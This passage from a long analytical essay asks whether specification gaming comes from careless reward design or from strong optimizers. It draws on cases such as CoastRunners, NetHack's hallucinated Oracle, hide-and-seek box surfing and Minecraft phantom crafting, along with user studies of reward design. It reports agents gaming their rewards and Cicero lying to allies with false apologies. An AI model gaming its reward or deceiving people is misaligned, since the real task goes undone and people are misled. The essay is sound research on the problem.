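| CoastRunners | The game's designers, for human players; OpenAI reused it in a benchmark | None described; OpenAI assumed that score would track finishing | None described; OpenAI proposed other ways of setting goals | Borrowed score |
| NetHack Challenge | The game's developers, for human players; the organizers reused it to rank programs | Scores from 20,000 winning human games | New measure suggested; some researchers still use the score as a reward | Borrowed score |
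| Grasping hand | Human judges, in a method meant to replace hand-written rewards | None described; the method allowed for random errors | Lines added to the scene to show depth | Weak observation |
| *Pokémon Red* | One programmer, to encourage exploration | Watching the agent train | One threshold raised | Shaping |

A borrowed score is a measure that somebody wrote for one purpose and somebody else uses for another. This fault also occurs outside games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a healthcare screening system trained to predict the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

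Sometimes a specifier describes the outcome incompletely, writing down a goal but omitting a condition. None of the four cases is mainly of this kind. The Lego reward is an example, because it ignored which way up the brick was. Another is a lens design in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Artificial evolution produced an optical system that met every formal requirement and outperformed two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to forbid.

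Krakovna and colleagues list CoastRunners under badly designed reward shaping and describe the points for targets as a bonus, but in OpenAI's own account those points were the whole reward. The difference affects what a careful specifier could have done. If OpenAI had rewarded finishing and added the targets as a bonus, applying the potential-based rule of Ng, Harada and Russell would have removed any gain from circling. But OpenAI had no reward for finishing, so it would first have had to write one and build a way to detect when a boat had finished.

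### Were the specifiers hurried?

None of the four accounts describes a deadline, a skipped test or a rushed reward. Whidden comes closest, calling the novelty bonus "the first reward function I implemented". Whidden tested this first draft by training an agent on it and watching, which is a reasonable way to work when a failure wastes some computing time and changing one number fixes it.

The NetHack contest is the clearest case of a faulty specification that was not written in haste. The organizers had data on human winners, and they ranked entries first by ascensions, which shows that they did not mistake the score for the goal. They spent the first month of the contest fixing small bugs in the environment before freezing it. Their fallback measure still failed because it steered weak programs toward safe play.

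In the main experiments with the preference method, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences and clips one or two seconds long, and the contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. That pace may not explain the fake grasp. OpenAI does not identify who judged the grasping task or how long they took, and a slower judge looking through the same camera would have lacked the same depth information.

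The accounts of the four cases give only one figure for time spent writing a reward, and it is for a different task. The OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand to make a simulated robot do a backflip, so that they could compare the result with their own method, which learned from human choices. It worked, though they found its backflip less elegant. This is the only reward known to have been written quickly, and it was not gamed, but a single example proves little.

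Most of the evidence fits a failed assumption better than it fits haste. Whether the assumption was reasonable is harder to settle, as CoastRunners shows. The score had served human players well enough, and the convention of relying on scores usually worked. But the scoring rules alone show that the game awards points for hitting targets and not for progress, which might have prompted someone to ask what a player who cared only about points would do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once the outcome is known. It also holds that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is true, but their surprise shows only what they expected, and a simple check might still have caught the problem.

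How much care a specification needs also depends on its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole, since the aim is to see how well the algorithm maximizes a given score. A research group has little reason to spend weeks perfecting the reward for a boat that can't hurt anyone. Most of the famous cases come from settings like these, where mistakes did little harm, so they are weak evidence about how often people would make such mistakes when more was at stake.

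Several of these measures had in a sense passed a test, but on human behaviour. CoastRunners' designers wrote its score for people who wanted to win races, and the NetHack sample came from people who had won. Researchers outside games have done the same. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a project that used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock and scored candidates by a standard criterion from geology. The search found structures that scored very well, but an expert said nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data would accept them. In another project it describes, researchers evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program and tested whether its output was in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items to be out of order.

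A human programmer wouldn't have submitted the empty list, so a test written with human programmers in mind didn't need to exclude it. An optimizer proposes candidates that no person would, and a measure can be reliable for a long time without ever being tested on one. This supports the optimizer reading because it explains why experienced people are caught out by measures they had good reason to trust. It also supports the specifier reading because it identifies a specific omission that specifiers can correct by running a search against the measure before relying on it. Whidden in effect did this, as did OpenAI when it noticed the circling boat in an internal benchmark.

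### What the catalogues leave out

Beyond these four cases, the evidence is mostly collections of examples. Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, draws on older lists and a public submission form. It had about 60 entries in 2020. Hadshar counted more than 70 in 2023 and noted that most of the clear examples came from toy environments. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the organizers wrote to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved.

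These collections show that gaming happens in many fields and with many methods, but they don't include a matching list of successes, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Seventy entries would mean a rate of 10% if researchers had written 700 specifications in the period covered, but 0.1% if they had written 70,000. The count of failures is also unreliable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes researchers who treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on, so the stories are passed on only in conversation.

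The three collections also overlap, so together they provide less evidence than three separate surveys would. CoastRunners and the grasping hand appear in both Krakovna's essay and the collection by Dharna and colleagues, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped lead the collection on digital evolution before working on the one with Dharna.

Selection also distorts the evidence about blame. Contributors send in results that surprised them, and organizers pick the most striking. A dull failure, such as a mistyped number that somebody corrected the same afternoon, is unlikely to be included, and a loophole that a careful specifier closed before training won't appear at all. Leaving out ordinary carelessness and cases where care prevented a failure removes evidence that specification gaming reveals a property of specifiers. Such a list will be full of failures that look unforeseeable, regardless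 of how many could have been foreseen.

The entries usually include the score, the exploit and the repair, but not how long the specifier worked, whether anyone else reviewed the specification, or what was checked beforehand. Testing whether care reduces gaming would require those facts for both failures and successes, so studies that observe people designing rewards are more informative than more anecdotes.

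Some reports of specification gaming omit a denominator that would have been easy to give. Every game in Gym Retro used the same reward rule, so OpenAI could have reported how many games it trained agents on and in how many of them the agent farmed points. It named two games and described the total only as "numerous".

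## What optimizers did after repairs and across methods

In a few case reports, researchers repaired an environment and kept training, used different methods on similar tasks, or began the same training from two starting points. None of these teams set out to measure how often gaming occurs, and usually more than one thing changed at a time. Still, these comparisons test the two readings' predictions in a way that a single anecdote can't.

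### Hide-and-seek before and after the walls

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if the seekers can see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of a game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The agents get no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

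The playground had no edge in early versions. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders that picked up a wall during their head start and ran backwards with it forever, which always won. OpenAI put walls around the playground and added a penalty (10 points in the published version) for going too far outside. Packt Hub, a technology news site that reported OpenAI's list of surprises, says the running appeared only "in rare cases". Both accounts can be right if few training runs found the trick but it always worked once found.

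The paper's appendix has a cleaner comparison. With one agent per team and no walls, training stopped after two stages of strategy, with hiders running away behind boxes they used as movable shields. With walls and everything else the same, it went through six stages. Larger teams reached four stages even without walls, so the effect of the walls depended on team size.

The six stages appeared over hundreds of millions of games. Hiders learned to build forts after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, seekers learned to use ramps to jump in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps away and locking them. The team believed this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfing" it to the fort. The simulator lets an agent push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground,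 so an agent that grips the box beneath it moves the box as well. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the forts but not the surfing. Agents also learned to push ramps out through the walls and to launch themselves into the air by hitting a ramp at the right angle.

The surfing appeared only after 110 million games. The environment did not change between the addition of the walls and that point, so the surfing is good evidence that continued training can turn up new exploits through more search, as the weak optimizer reading predicts.

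It is much weaker evidence that repairs breed new exploits. The movement rule that made surfing possible did not come from the repair. Seekers have no reason to learn to use ramps when hiders can win by running away, so the missing walls had probably been hiding another fault. A defender of the specifier reading would count two bugs, one hidden behind the other, and expect such bugs to run out. Baker and colleagues think that the range of strategies in this environment is bounded and that agents probably won't get past the sixth stage, in which hiders lock every box before the seekers can move. Competition also complicates the comparison, because seekers needed to surf only because the hiders had learned to lock the ramps, and an agent training alone would not have faced that pressure.

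Surfing also may not be gaming, because the seekers did find the hiders, which is what the reward was for. Baker and colleagues present surfing as one of the skills that emerged, but elsewhere in the paper they list it among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment.

The only figures on how much a rule change hinders an optimizer come from a variant of the game in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in, although the team had expected large forts around the food. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers had added a penalty for coming close to a wall, and they tried three versions of the penalty.

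| When hiders paid a penalty for being near a wall | Training before the trapping appeared | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion samples | One hider stayed in the corner with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion samples | All the hiders got out before the penalty began |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion samples | Hiders stayed in the middle and pushed the seekers with a long box |

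Under the strictest rule, the strategy took four times as much training to learn, but the agents still learned it. Trapping the seekers does protect the food, so this is more an unexpected solution than an exploit, and the penalty was never meant to stop it. But it shows that a rule against one way of doing something may only delay the result if the result is still rewarded.

### StarCraft and a repair that may not have worked

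The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) is a set of small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A separate learning agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. By default, the agents receive a shaped reward for damaging and killing enemies, with a bonus for winning. A simpler option gives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

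Some enemy soldiers have shields that grow back when nobody is hitting them. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave these soldiers alive, let their shields recover and then damage them again. Under the potential-based rule of Ng, Harada and Russell, the agents would have lost reward for every point of shield an enemy regained, so a cycle of damage and recovery would have earned nothing.

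The other exploit involved the edge of the battlefield. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, recalled that rewards were rising and the team thought training was on course until they watched the battles. The agents were running out of the area where the learning system controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over their soldiers and fought quite competently. The team changed the boundary to prevent this.

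Dharna and colleagues say the designers patched the shield exploit and the agents then broke the simulator. Foerster's account does not fit that order well, because it places the simulator escapes in "the first experiments", which used no reward shaping. Without a reward for damage, agents gain no reward from farming shields. The two exploits therefore seem to belong to two versions of the reward, and the case is poor evidence that one repair led to the next exploit. It is better evidence that agents can game a reward that closely matches the goal, since a reward for winning is about as close to "win battles" as a specifier can get, and agents still gamed it through a gap in the environment.

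The later history of the shield problem favours the specifier reading. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on training cooperating agents, hypothesizes that agents might still be rewarded when enemies regained health, because the released reward took an absolute value. An absolute value counts a recovery of 10 points the same as damage of 10 points. Other users noticed something similar. The project's public issue list, as copied by the indexing service Ecosyste.ms, includes a report headed "Bug in Reward function" and a proposed fix headed "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Both were still open more than three years after users filed them.

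The maintainers may have had a reason to leave the reward alone. Samvelyan and colleagues ask everyone to use the default reward so that results are comparable, and a corrected reward would make old and new results harder to compare. Whatever the reason, a known fault with a proposed repair stayed in a widely used benchmark, and no optimizer was responsible for that. (The benchmark had another weakness that researchers found later. *SMACv2* (2022) replaced the fixed battles with randomly generated ones, to make sure that agents had to react to what they observed.)

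### Falling, sliding and walking upside down

Simulated walkers are the usual example of different methods finding the same trick. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, which turned their height into speed. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. In 2018 David Ha let a reinforcement-learning agent change the dimensions of its own body, and it developed very long legs and fell forward toward its goal.

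Different methods found almost the same exploit, but both tasks had the same flaw. They let the search choose the body and rewarded it for covering ground, so the match is weak evidence about optimizers. If anything, the 24 years between the two cases count slightly against specifiers, since Sims's remedy was simple and long known.

Another pair of walkers seems at first to show the same convergence. A six-legged robot, trained by the evolutionary method MAP-Elites, flipped onto its back and moved without its feet touching the ground. Years later, Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet rarely touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues cite the pair as a sign that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely find similar exploits.

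The two methods are less independent than that suggests. Both are quality-diversity searches, which look for many different ways of doing a task and try to fill in every combination of some chosen features. For both robots, one of those features was the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and its range included zero. The researchers thought zero was impossible, but they had included it among the targets, and the search found a way to reach it.

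The humanoid case is more useful as a comparison between two specifications. The standard version of the task ends a run when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed that rule to see what would happen, and the sliding appeared. With the rule in place, falling over would have ended the run before the robot could slide for long. The rule is usually there to save computing time and make learning more stable, but it also helped define walking. A specifier who removed it only to simplify the code could have made the exploit possible without changing the reward.

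Krakovna and colleagues describe another walker, made by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet, that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem in such cases is more a failure of abstraction than a software bug. The designer, probably without noticing, assumed something about how bodies move that was false in the simulator.

Gaming also occurs in systems that use neither evolution nor trial and error. Chu and colleagues (2017) studied CycleGAN, an image-translation program, as it turned aerial photographs into maps and back again. Part of its score depended on how closely the final photograph matched the original. A plain map doesn't contain all the detail of a photograph, so the program learned to store that detail in the map as a faint pattern that people can't see. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph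 although the map showed only flat grey there. This is stronger evidence than the walkers that gaming is general, since the program learned by adjusting itself to reduce a measured error. However, no solution could have done the task as intended, because the specifier required the program to recover information that the intended map leaves out.

### A new exploit in an old NetHack task

The best-known example of stronger search exposing an old loophole comes from *NetHack*, the dungeon game whose score misled contestants in 2021. In one standard task, an agent has to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier learning methods often failed to get there. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) built Motif, which gave an agent extra reward based on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the game. Their agent recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate.

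When the researchers examined the games, they found that the agent was staying on the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. During a hallucination, the game displays every monster as some other monster and changes which one at each step, so eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was beside the agent, so it recorded a win.

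The trick only requires the agent to wait. If the game chose each disguise evenly from 400 monsters, an agent that stood beside one hallucinated monster for 1,000 steps would have about a 92% chance of seeing the Oracle at least once.

The faulty check had always been in the environment, but none of the earlier algorithms tested there had exploited it. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that their extra reward made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. If so, this matches the top row of the predictions table, where a stronger optimizer finds an exploit in an unchanged specification.

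There are two reasons for caution. First, the extra reward is part of the specification, in the sense used here, so Motif changed what the agent was rewarded for as well as how well it searched, and only the check stayed the same. Second, the earlier agents mostly failed at the task, so they avoided gaming it partly because they weren't competent enough, like the Lego arm when it had only the plain stacking reward. A method that often reached the real Oracle and never the hallucinated one would have been a much better baseline.

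The repair would be easy, since the program could check the real Oracle's location, which the game has to track, instead of what the screen shows. But that doesn't make the fault careless, because to expect it, a specifier would have had to think about hallucination while writing a test for reaching a place.

### The circuit that became a radio

People write every rule in a simulator, so a patient enough specifier could in principle read them all. Bird and Layzell (2002) ran artificial evolution on a physical circuit board, which has no complete list of rules. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. To force an unusual solution, they left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm. A circuit scored points for producing any measurable output, for being close to the target frequency, and for holding that frequency steady.

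Evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was using the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, rather than generating its own oscillation.

This is the most impressive physical case for the view that specification gaming reveals a property of optimizers. No engineer would list the neighbouring computers among the relevant features of an oscillator. Dharna and colleagues conclude that once an optimizer operates in the real world, anything that can influence its score becomes part of the environment.

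A specifier doesn't need the full list, though, if the score measures the result well enough. The experiment sampled each circuit's output for 2 milliseconds, which is 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the borrowed radio signals were stable for that long. A longer sample would have exposed this circuit, as the oscilloscope did, and so would moving it to another room. A circuit that used a steadier signal might have passed the longer test, and then only the move would have exposed it. The specifier could have broadened the test in both ways without knowing where the signal came from.

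Learned simulators have a similar problem. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate the video game *Doom*, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent sometimes moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing, which the real game does not allow. They explained that such an agent tends to end up in situations far from the imitation's training data, where the imitation is wrong. Here too, the check is simply to run the agent in the real game and see whether it still survives.

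### Go, where the score is the goal

If optimization alone produced gaming, the strongest optimizers should show it everywhere. The usual counterexample is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. In the second game, it played its 37th move on the fifth line of the board, though players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Some observers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win, and people now study it. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own.

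Krakovna and colleagues use the same move to argue that unexpected solutions are desirable when the specification is right. The specification in Go is unusually good because the rules determine exactly who has won, and winning is all the designers wanted. AlphaGo Zero searched extensively through self-play and learned to play better Go.

The comparison with the boat race or the NetHack contest changes too much at once to isolate the effect of the reward. Go also has a closed environment, in which the rules list every legal move and there is no physics to get wrong. The StarCraft agents that left the battlefield help separate the two factors. Foerster's team trained these far weaker agents on something close to a plain reward for winning, and they still gamed the task. An exact reward was therefore not enough to prevent gaming, and the lack of gaps in Go's environment mattered too. The StarCraft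 result also shows that a weak optimizer can game more than a very strong one if only the weak one has a flaw to exploit.

Go attracted AI researchers partly because its rules are so clear, so AlphaGo can't show how often real tasks can be specified that well. Even board games are harder to specify when they involve more human interaction. Meta's program Cicero (2022) played *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate in ordinary language before they move. Its designers restricted its messages to ones that matched its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero was about to do something an ally would dislike, it stopped writing to that ally. On the next turn it would often apologize for not having seen the ally's message in time, and this worked well.

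The apology was false, but the restriction did not cover it because it wasn't about a plan. Zijlstra thinks Cicero picked up the phrase from human players in its training data, so optimization may have had little to do with the wording. Even so, winning remained an exact goal, and the trouble appeared in the honesty condition that people had added to it.

### Two starting points in Minecraft

The Minecraft experiments come closest to changing only the optimizer. In a 2022 project called Video PreTraining, OpenAI researchers first trained a model to imitate people playing *Minecraft* in online videos. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it goals such as getting a diamond, rewarding it for obtaining the items needed along the way.

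Because of a glitch in the game, if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The reward program counted the item as obtained. When the researchers started reinforcement learning from their general model, it ended up doing this "phantom crafting". It collected the reward for a crafting table without having one, so it never made a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real table.

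The researchers had already trained a second version of the model on the opening minutes of human games, when players make exactly these basic items. With the same reward, game and learning algorithm, and with the same glitch available, that version learned to craft properly and did not fall into the trap. The two cases differed in the behaviour that the search started from.

This shows that a flawed specification doesn't by itself determine whether gaming occurs. The difference isn't clearly one of optimizer strength, because either model could be called the stronger one. The general model had seen a much wider range of play, while the specialized one was better prepared for this task. The researchers' explanation, that the specialized model had a firmer grasp of basic crafting, is a hypothesis.

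Knowledge taken from human writing seems to have led an agent to an exploit in Motif, while knowledge taken from human play led an agent away from one in Minecraft. The difference in rewards probably explains why. A hallucinated Oracle completes the NetHack task, so no honest route could have scored higher. A phantom table in Minecraft is rewarded once and then cuts the agent off from the pickaxe, the ore and every later reward. Dharna and colleagues suggest that a model which already reaches those later rewards often enough will abandon the glitch if it comes across it again. This matches the last column of the toy model, where honest work scores higher than the exploit and a search that gets far enough stops gaming. It is still unclear whether the general model would have abandoned the glitch with more training.

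Tying the reward to the game's record of crafting events could have made the question unnecessary. The game does not record phantom crafting as a crafting event, so neither model would have been rewarded for it.

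## Studies of people designing rewards

Case reports rarely record what a specifier tried, considered and rejected. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people write rewards for the same small task to collect this information. The participants came from four US research universities, and 17 were PhD students. All had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth.

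Each participant had one hour and received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished among the ten best. They chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best combination. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes.

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid. The researchers saw them struggling and gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

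A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is matches the goal exactly. Every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added shaping. They had a reason beyond habit, since the bonus went to those who trained the best agents and shaping can speed up learning in this task.

Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards by computing the best policy for each one almost exactly, so a weak learning algorithm could not mask a fault in the reward. They called a reward valid for a layout if its best policy kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the exact reward did. For the easiest layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid. For the hardest, with food and water in opposite corners, 47% were valid and the other 53% failed to encode the task.

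### Why it can pay to stay at the water

One participant, P25, reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. The table shows the resulting reward next to the exact one and that of another participant, P23. The last three rows give the average reward per step for two ways of behaving, calculated from the rules of the game without discounting.

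| | Exact reward | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Average per step:* staying at the water | 0 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| *Average per step:* trips to food 3 steps away | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| *Average per step:* trips to food 9 steps away | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.39 |

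An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry. It goes ten steps on average before it becomes thirsty, and the next drink ends the thirst. Under P25's reward it therefore collects 0.3 ten times and −1.0 once in every 11 steps, a total of 2.0, or 0.18 per step.

On the 4×4 grid, food can be as far as nine steps from the water. If the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty, the walk earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent then eats until it becomes thirsty, earning on average 8.65 (nine steps at 1.0 and one at −0.35). It walks back hungry and thirsty, losing 9, and its first drink earns 0.3. The whole trip earns 2.65 in 29 steps, or 0.09 per step, half of what the agent would have earned by staying put. On 61% of trips, the agent gets thirsty before it can eat and has to turn back. Including those trips, the average is −0.08 per step.

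When the food is three steps away, the trips earn 0.32 per step and the best policy is the intended one. By the same calculation, P25's reward works for food up to four steps from the water and fails from five. Nobody could see this limit by looking at the four numbers. The obvious repair, cutting the 0.3 to 0, would still fail for the longest trips. Staying at the water would then average −0.09 per step, while the trips would average −0.20 because the walk back loses so much reward.

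Booth and colleagues found in their transcripts that 83% of participants talked about how good each state was and set the rewards to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that an agent can visit a state many times. A learning algorithm maximizes the sum, so a mildly good state that the agent can occupy forever may yield more total reward than an excellent one that takes effort to reach. Potential-based shaping is meant to prevent this fault.

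Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. But P23's reward gives 0.5 for being in that state, and on the hardest layouts the best policy under this reward is to stay in it.

### Tuning a reward to one optimizer

The study also tested whether participants had overfitted, meaning that they had tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. The test covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least for the easiest layouts. The researchers retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. With one algorithm, for instance, agents trained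 on a reward that P20 had discarded were fed for about 28 steps per game, averaged over training, compared with 0.2 for the reward P20 submitted.

The 68% probably overstates how many participants made a serious mistake. A lead of four fed steps in a 200-step game, with one of three algorithms, was enough to count. The test also left out the algorithm the participant had chosen.

The same paper gives firmer evidence from a computer experiment, in which Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well fed the agents were. They then repeated this with one setting of the algorithm changed. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. In a smaller comparison of different algorithms, the same reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

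A specifier who tests a reward with one optimizer therefore learns little about how well it will work with another. This fits the optimizer reading, on which a specification can fail when the optimizer changes. But many of the low scores may come from agents that learned nothing rather than from agents that gamed the reward.

### Time and understanding

Every participant had one hour, so the study cannot show how they would have done with more time. Its main finding, that most participants misjudged how a reward works, counts against haste as the explanation, because people can keep making that kind of mistake however long they have.

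More time would have allowed more testing, though. Each training run placed the food and water at random in one of 12 arrangements, and only the four that put them in opposite corners were hard. A participant who trained an agent on the final reward only once had a two-in-three chance of not testing that reward on a hard layout.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, timed 11 practitioners as they chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They told the practitioners that a domain expert had ranked 12 recorded games from best to worst. When participants had only the rewards and the ranked games, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than guessing. Six of the 11 spent longer in this condition than with help but chose worse. One called it "very hard to just look at the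 reward function and guess" the result. Confused people also take longer, so this does not prove that extra time is useless.

The help was a score for how closely a reward's ranking of the games matched the expert's. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a car whose reward is 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who completes 90% of trips and crashes on the rest earns $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$ on average, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. There are six ways to pair the completed trip, the parked car, the crash and this driver, and the reward's ranking matches human judgment on the other five. That gives a score of $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$, where 1 is perfect agreement.

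With this score on the screen, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% with an added chart. The score does the adding up that most of Booth's participants had skipped, so people only have to say which outcome is better, which is easier. But the study generated the "expert" ranking from the task's true measure, so it assumed a flawless expert, and it did not count the time a real one would need.

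### How practitioners work

The participants' methods resemble ordinary practice. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All the driving researchers who described their methods to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

The driving study also applied a stricter test than its comparison of a crashed car with a parked one. It calculated how often a car could crash before a reward scored driving no higher than staying parked. For the car in the last example, the answer is one trip in six, since five completed trips earn 50 and one crash loses it. Knox and colleagues worked this out for nine published rewards. None demanded safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game.)

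One possible defence of small crash penalties is that a large one may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Designers would then have to keep the true reward separate from the training aids. Of the 19 papers in the review, 13 clearly used reward shaping. The team closely examined eight of the shaped rewards and found no such separation in any of them, nor any guarantee that the shaping was harmless.

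Trial and error removes some faults. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and suggest that the designers had caught those while tuning. Trial and error works less well for faults that appear only in situations nobody tried.

They also note that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning has four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure is given. Poor training would explain the pattern at least as well as hurry would. A field can correct poor training, but there is little sign that this one has. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards were still often poorly formulated and rarely took the driving context into account. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes trial and error as still common among experts, although it relies on Booth's and Knox's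 studies for this claim.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

One way to reduce the damage is to accept that people write faulty rewards and change how the optimizer uses them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the written reward $\tilde r$ as a clue to the intended reward $r^*$. They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$, the one the designer had in mind:

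$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\mid \tilde r,\tilde M\,]\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the path the robot takes when it follows $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ represents how competent the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which intended rewards could explain the written one.

In the paper's test, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, but the test map does. Any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot infers that the written reward holds no information about lava. It then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through it.

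Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed on the test map. The literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both identified. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

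In these tests the specifier and the written reward stayed the same, and bad outcomes became rarer because the optimizer stopped treating the reward as a complete statement of the goal. Some of the problem therefore comes from the optimizer's literalness, a design choice that the two readings tend to overlook. However, a robot cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar dangers such as lava will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

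The method also depends on its assumption about designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise assumes that the designer has approximately solved the problem for the training environment. Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for the approach, and the 83% success rate on easy layouts fits the assumption. Their diagnosis, that most participants scored each state by how good it is, fits less well because this error is systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who makes independent random errors, and said that they had yet to deal with systematic ones.

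In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan used the same idea to make reward design easier. Participants recruited online wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a program inferred one common reward from them. In a grid task with 30 people and a robot-arm task with 60, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments at once. It also cut regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, by 69.8% in environments the participants had not seen.

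Participants designed better rewards in half the time, which is strong evidence that the way people work matters apart from how long they take. But the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it vanished when each contained all five. Participants also saw the desired path, so they did not have to decide what they wanted.

### Repairing a reward from feedback

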